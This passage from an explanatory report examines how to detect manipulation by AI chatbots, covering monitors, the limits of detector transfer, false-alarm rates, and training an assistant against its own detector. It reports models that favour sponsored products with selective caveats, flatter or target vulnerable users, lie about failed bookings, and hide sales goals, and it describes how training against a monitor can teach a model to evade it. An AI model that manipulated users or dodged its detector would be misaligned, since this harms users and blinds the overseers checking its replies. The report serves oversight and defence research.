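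Detection accuracy is the average of participants' scores. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and the others scored the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Most low scores came from people who noticed nothing. When the chatbot had plain instructions to persuade, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books those participants named were sponsored. The 35.1% for people who could see the labels is surprisingly low, though some may not have considered an openly labelled promotion to be bias.

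Because the computer chose the sponsored books at random, differences in quality cannot explain why the models treated sponsored and other books differently. Without a sales goal, the models described both in much the same language. With plain instructions to persuade, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book. They also added caveats to the other books more often, by 55 percentage points.

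These caveats predicted sponsored choices better than any other tactic the researchers measured. The models chose their own tactics, so this does not prove that the caveats changed people's minds. A detector could miss this persuasion because a remark like "Some readers find the middle section slow" looks like honest criticism. The bias becomes visible only when someone notices that the sponsored books never get such remarks.

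The stakes were low because each participant chose one cheap book in one session. The share of participants who kept their book instead of taking a dollar did not differ significantly between the five groups. The study therefore shows that an operator's goal can redirect people's choices, but not that they ended up worse off.

### What a known author makes possible

An operator can ask a chatbot to write the same editorial 100 times, or to write it again as if the chatbot had a different owner, which nobody can ask of a newspaper.

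Suppose the savings company asks its assistant the same question about outside advice 100 times with the instruction to keep users away from advisers and 100 times without it. The assistant discourages the user from seeing an adviser in 62 replies with the instruction and 4 without it. If the instruction never prevents a discouraging reply, it accounts for (62 − 4) / 62, or about 94%, of the 62 discouraging replies given under it. The company can then be fairly confident that the instruction caused any particular one of those replies, even one whose wording looks innocent.

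The company could also change which fund it wants to promote, much as the book study randomised sponsorship. If the assistant always adds its caveats to whichever funds the company isn't promoting, the quality of the funds doesn't explain the caveats.

Both tests can reveal an operator's goal, but they can miss what the model learned in training. If an assistant flatters users with or without a sales goal, removing the goal will show no difference. A developer can look for such a habit by comparing versions of the model from before and after a change in training. The developer can also inspect the reward by scoring two replies that differ only in a line of praise. If the reply with praise scores higher, training has been rewarding praise.

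The choice of test users also matters, because resampling replies to one confident user would never reveal the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. They recommend examining flagged replies to the kinds of users and questions used in the model's training, which usually only the developer can do. Outside auditors often can't see the standing instructions either, and the detectors Jiang and colleagues trained did little better than chance at recognising concealed operator goals in unfamiliar models.

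### Warnings based on the assistant's own plan

DISARM, the warning tool that Smith and colleagues built, relied on even closer access to the author because it took its labels from the manipulative assistant's plan. Before each reply, the assistant had to choose at most one manipulative tactic and one hidden incentive from a list. After the third reply, DISARM warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative, and they could then open any flagged message to see the relevant phrase and an explanation.

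People who saw these warnings moved 78% less towards the assistant's goal than the control group. Both groups became more confident in their views by about the same amount, so the warnings did not work by leaving people unsure what to think. Most people who saw the warnings did not become critics of the assistant either. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the assistant's motives.

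Without the plan, the tool would need a classifier that reads only the conversation. The one Smith and colleagues tried agreed with human annotators barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.11 at best). The 78% therefore shows what accurate warnings can achieve, but it is weak evidence of how well a tool would work if it had to guess the tactic from the text.

The assistant in this experiment named its tactics because the researchers had told it to pick them from a list. If an operator built a similar tool by displaying a model's reasoning, that reasoning might not reveal the model's tactics. When Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Displaying that reasoning would have reassured users instead of warning them.

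## Retraining and testing detectors on assistant replies

To check an assistant's replies for manipulation, an operator can run a news-trained classifier unchanged, prompt a language model with the news taxonomy, train a classifier on human conversations labelled for manipulation, or train one on labelled assistant replies. These four options are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

Using a news classifier unchanged requires no new labels. The best argument for doing so is that Jose and colleagues' detector flagged 77% to 99% of the propaganda articles that models wrote on request. But their technique classifiers don't cover every propaganda technique, even in news. After the researchers dropped the technique called "doubt", the remaining five accounted for about 68% of the marked instances in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. None of the five covers flattery or nudging users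 away from outside advice.

### Prompting a language model with the news taxonomy

A prompted model needs no training examples, and the operator can add tactics missing from the news taxonomy to its instructions. But the taxonomy was written for news, so a model that struggles to apply it to news articles is unlikely to apply it well to assistant replies.

In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, Jose and Greenstadt (2024) had three models find and name six techniques in news articles. GPT-4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.16. They compare this with 0.67 for the best system in SemEval-2020, but systems in that competition received the marked passages and only had to name the technique, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 2019 detector, which had to find the passages itself, scored 0.14.

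Newer models do better on easier versions of the task. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single sentences, mostly from news, with the 23-technique taxonomy. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) had models identify which of 14 techniques appeared anywhere in an article.

| Task (English) | Best prompted model | Best trained classifier | Trivial program |
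|---|---|---|---|
| Find phrases and name 6 techniques | GPT-4, 0.16 | 0.14 (2019 detector) | – |
| Name 23 techniques in a sentence | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Name 14 techniques in an article | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44–0.51 |

The figures are F1 scores. The first row gives every technique equal weight and the other two give every label equal weight, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

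The article scores look good partly because long articles contain many techniques. Creanga and colleagues' recall figures fit a test with 358 correct labels. A program that listed all 14 techniques for every article would then have an F1 of 0.51 if those labels cover the 75 development articles, or 0.44 if they cover the 90 test articles. When GPT-4.1 had to explain its choices, it came close to listing every technique, with 95% recall and 37% precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.94 for loaded language but 0.18 for bandwagon, and its average across the 14 techniques was only 0.52.

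A chatbot reply is usually closer in length to a few sentences than to an article, so the sentence-level scores are the better guide. GPT-5 scored 0.28 on sentences, about the same as Gemini. Both models did better when they only had to decide whether a sentence contained any propaganda technique, scoring about 0.66 on the average of the F1 for propaganda and the F1 for clean text. On the same measure, the best trained classifier scored 0.74 and a coin flip scored 0.47.

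Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be correct detections. Jose and Greenstadt point out that the human annotators often missed passages at first, so a model could be marked wrong for finding propaganda that the annotators had overlooked.

Training a model on news labels before using it on chat could make it perform worse there. When Kmainasi and colleagues trained a small model only on English, its F1 for naming techniques in Arabic fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Even within English, training on a larger and newer collection raised the score on new test sentences from 0.58 to 0.71 but lowered it on an older test set from 0.64 to 0.59. A change of language is more drastic than a change from news to chat, so the Arabic result points to a risk but can't be used to estimate how much the score would fall on chat.

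### Training on human conversations

In conversations between people, unlike in news, the target answers back. There are three main collections of these conversations. Wang and colleagues labelled 4,000 film dialogues for MentalManip, and a second collection has 1,038 courtroom exchanges. Gao and colleagues thought these two covered too little real manipulation, so they took 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos.

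Classifiers trained on MentalManip were right only eight percentage points more often than a program that flags everything, even when tested on more film dialogues. Identifying which tactic is used is harder. In *SELF-PERCEPT*, the best prompting method had an F1 between 0.05 and 0.16 on the film dialogues for each of denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalisation.

The larger problem is that manipulation between people differs in purpose and tone from manipulation by an assistant. In one of the model-written abuse conversations in *ConVAWG*, a man demands a photo to prove that his partner is on the bus. A detector trained on such conversations might catch a companion app that begs a user to stay, but it might miss the savings assistant, which sounds nothing like him.

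### ChatbotManip

The most direct approach is to label assistant conversations. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) collected human labels for 553 conversations. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B wrote them, each playing both the chatbot and the user. Every prompt gave the model a scenario, several possible outcomes and one to push. In one scenario, an airport assistant tries to sell a family a paid fast pass by making them feel guilty. Others involved personal decisions, past referendums and controversial opinions.

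Most prompts named one of seven tactics: guilt-tripping, peer pressure, gaslighting, fear enhancement, emotional blackmail, reciprocity pressure (doing a small favour first) and negging (making people feel bad about themselves so that they comply). The other prompts were instructions to be persuasive or helpful. Seven people who had passed a screening test then rated the conversations on a seven-point scale for each tactic and for manipulation in general.

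| Chatbot's instructions | Judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| Use a named tactic | 84% |
| Be persuasive | 75% |
| Be helpful | 10% |

The middle row gives operators reason to doubt that "be persuasive" is a harmless instruction, because annotators saw gaslighting in 56% of those conversations. However, the paper's definition of gaslighting is broader than the everyday meaning, since it includes making users doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the chatbot. The threshold may also be generous, because a tactic counted as present if its average rating was at least 4, the neutral midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale.

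The researchers tested both prompted models and small classifiers trained on the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted without examples, had an average F1 of 0.62 across the seven tactics and general manipulation. The best small classifier, which used BERT to encode each sentence and a second network to process the sequence, scored 0.61. Two others, Longformer and DeBERTa, scored 0.52 and 0.48.

Despite the near tie, Gemini did much better than the small classifier at detecting whether a conversation was manipulative at all, which is probably what an operator would ask first. Gemini scored 0.91 and the small classifier 0.81. Based on the number of annotations for each kind of prompt, about 67% of the conversations were manipulative, so a program that flagged everything would score about 0.80. The paper also describes the data as 80% manipulative, 10% persuasive and 10% helpful by prompt, and with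 that mix the same program would score 0.86. Gemini was therefore clearly better than flagging everything, while the small classifier was at most barely better.

Even Gemini would raise many false alarms. Since 67% of the conversations were manipulative, its precision of 87% and recall of 96% imply that it flagged about 29% of the non-manipulative ones. The small classifier flagged about 45% of them, but it beat Gemini on some tactics, including gaslighting (0.75 against 0.63) and fear (0.72 against 0.62), so training on assistant conversations was somewhat useful.

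The training set may be too small. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on thousands of replies, and on customer chats these clearly beat prompted judges at recognising exploitation. But with only 824 training replies, AUROC fell from 89% to 61%. An operator with only a few hundred labels would probably do better using them to test a prompted model than to train a classifier.

ChatbotManip also has no label for flattery. In addition, a model that writes both sides of a conversation can make the user give in at any point. Contro and colleagues consider the detectors too unreliable for real oversight and recommend adding conversations with real users.

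### How to run a sound transfer test

A transfer test measures how well a detector trained on one kind of text works on another. Testing a news-trained detector on assistant replies is easy to do badly, and published studies show most of the possible mistakes.

1. Take the clean replies from the same assistants as the manipulative ones. In the Persuaficial benchmark, people wrote all the clean texts, so a detector trained on it could succeed just by recognising machine prose.
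2. Include the user's message. In Jiang and colleagues' swap test, a detector that read only the reply was right exactly half the time. In their more realistic mix of replies, adding the message raised one detector's precision from 55% to 65% and its recall from 58% to 67%.
3. Have people label the replies without knowing what instructions the assistant had. The annotators who checked Persuaficial's rewrites knew what each text was supposed to contain, which could have made them more likely to find it.
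4. Use those people's judgement as the label, even when it contradicts the instructions. In ChatbotManip, treating every "be persuasive" conversation as clean would have mislabelled three quarters of them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that their chatbot did not always carry out the manipulation in its script.
5. Keep whole tactics, models and scenarios out of the training data. Jiang and colleagues' detectors lost 11 points of AUROC on a kind of vulnerability they had not seen. ChatbotManip has about five annotations for each of its 20 referendums, and its training and test sets were balanced by tactic and model, which does not stop the same referendum appearing in both.
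6. Report what a program that flags everything would score. The news-trained detector with an F1 of 0.670 on political speeches looked passable until one noticed that such a program scores 0.667.

The test also needs a random sample of ordinary conversations, because replies that researchers provoke can show what a detector misses but not how often it would interrupt users with false alarms.

### False alarms at realistic base rates

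If *r* is the detector's recall, *f* is the share of clean replies it wrongly flags, and π is the share of replies that are manipulative, then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Suppose recall is 0.80, which is probably generous for softly worded manipulation. For *f*, take the 14.4% of Llama's neutral articles that Jose and colleagues' detector flagged. Here is what 10,000 replies would produce:

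| Manipulative replies | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 1,426 | 5% |
| 9.1% | 728 | 1,309 | 36% |

The 9.1% is the share of exploitative pushes in a mix of replies from Jiang and colleagues. Half of those replies came from assistants with a sales goal. In the first row, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need 50 hours to find 80 manipulative replies.

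The 14.4% rate comes from articles and may be quite different for chat. Chatbot replies are shorter, so they have less room for stray cues, but they contain more questions and practical warnings, which technique classifiers tend to misclassify. The rate also depends heavily on which model wrote the text.

Base rates vary even more between products. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The same imaginary detector would have a precision of 89% on PolyBuzz and 46% on Chai, and all its flags on Flourish would be false.

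Longer conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If the detector checked ten clean replies and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of them 79% of the time (1 − 0.856^10). Errors within a conversation probably cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but users who saw warnings in even half of their harmless conversations would soon ignore the warnings.

If 1% of replies are manipulative, the detector can flag at most 0.8% of clean replies for half of its flags to be correct. An operator could be about 95% confident that the detector meets this limit if it raised no false alarms on 375 randomly chosen clean replies. Checking those replies takes a day or two, which is much less work than building a training set.

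### When annotators disagree

The quality of a detector is limited by its labels, and people disagree about manipulation. In ChatbotManip, agreement beyond chance (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61 for general manipulation, 0.23 for guilt-tripping and 0.17 for negging. Alpha can be low even when annotators mostly agree if one answer is much more common than the other, because chance agreement is then high. On a measure less sensitive to this imbalance, agreement was 0.80 for general manipulation and 0.50 for negging, but only 0.36 for guilt-tripping.

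Annotators can agree much more easily on a narrow question, such as whether a chatbot ignored someone's goodbye, than on whether it was "being manipulative". De Freitas and colleagues asked which of a few specific tactics appeared in a reply to a goodbye, and agreement was at least 0.91 for every app. An operator could ask annotators whether a reply discourages outside advice, and decide separately when that is acceptable.

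Researchers often leave out replies whose labels are disputed. De Freitas and colleagues analysed only replies on which both raters agreed, and Jiang and colleagues tested their detectors only on replies that two judging models labelled the same way. This gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier than real use, where the detector must also score borderline replies. It would be better to report separate scores for clear and disputed cases.

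Some disagreement among annotators is informative. If three out of five think a reply pressures the user, labeling it "manipulative" discards the other two judgments. Developers can instead train the detector to predict the share of people who would object to a reply, which lets the operator decide how large a share should trigger a review.

### Training an assistant against its detector

An operator with a detector may want to penalise the assistant in training whenever the detector flags a reply. This could teach the assistant to manipulate less, or to manipulate in ways the detector misses.

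Suppose 10,000 replies include 100 manipulative ones, and the detector catches 80 of them. After the assistant is trained, the detector catches only 8. If the assistant stopped manipulating in the other 72 cases, 28 manipulative replies remain, made up of the 8 that the detector catches and the 20 it always missed. If the assistant instead switched to softer wording in half of those 72 cases, 64 remain. The operator sees correct flags fall by 90% either way, but manipulation falls by 72% in the first case and only 36% in the second. The detector also becomes a poor check on the result, because its recall drops from 80% to 29% in the first case and 13% in the second.

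The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained switched in this way, from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of the trip. The fine-tuned Llama that Jose and colleagues tested is more encouraging, since blinded readers agreed that its articles were no longer propaganda. But its training never rewarded it for evading the detector. Training directly against the detector would push the model harder toward propaganda that the detector misses.

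Jiang and colleagues told some assistants to hide their sales goal and write like a neutral adviser, which gives some idea of what a less detectable assistant might look like. Among the open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the goal fell from 54.1% to 26.2%, and the extra exploitation of distressed customers almost disappeared. The extra exploitation of customers short of money fell only from 10.4 to 10.2 percentage points. One Gemini reply compared the costs of laser treatment in a balanced tone, then offered a customer with little money a payment plan for the $3,000 package.

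Their detector still distinguished exploitation from other sales talk in these replies, with an AUROC of about 90%, so a calmer tone alone did not defeat it. However, these assistants were only told to be discreet. They lacked the feedback that an assistant trained against the detector would get about which wording it flags.

The simplest precaution is to keep a set of human labels out of training. An operator could train the assistant with one detector and have people label a random sample of replies before and after. If the share of replies the detector flags falls much more than the share people label as propaganda, the assistant is learning to avoid the detector's cues.

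### What news-trained detectors can still do

Detectors trained on news remain useful where an assistant's output resembles that news. If someone asks a chatbot for an article claiming that a minority is plotting to ruin the country, the article will likely contain the loaded language and appeals to fear that these detectors find easily. A developer could give each new version of a model the same few hundred requests for political propaganda and use a detector to check whether the model has become more willing to write it.

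Comparing versions also makes individual errors less important. If the detector's recall and false-alarm rate are known for this kind of article, the true share of propaganda is

(share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

If the detector still catches 80% of propaganda and wrongly flags 14.4% of other articles, a version with 40% of its articles flagged would be writing propaganda in about 39% of them. If 20% of the next version's articles were flagged, the true share would be about 9%. Propaganda would have fallen by more than three quarters while flags fell by half. People need to check a sample of each version's articles to make sure the two rates still apply, much as Jose and colleagues did with 200 Llama articles.

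A human reviewer still needs to check each flag. Kmainasi and colleagues warn that propaganda detectors can suppress satire and legitimate criticism, and recommend using them to assist trained reviewers. For example, if a history teacher asks a chatbot for a wartime poster slogan to show a class, a good detector should flag the reply, but the teacher should still receive it.
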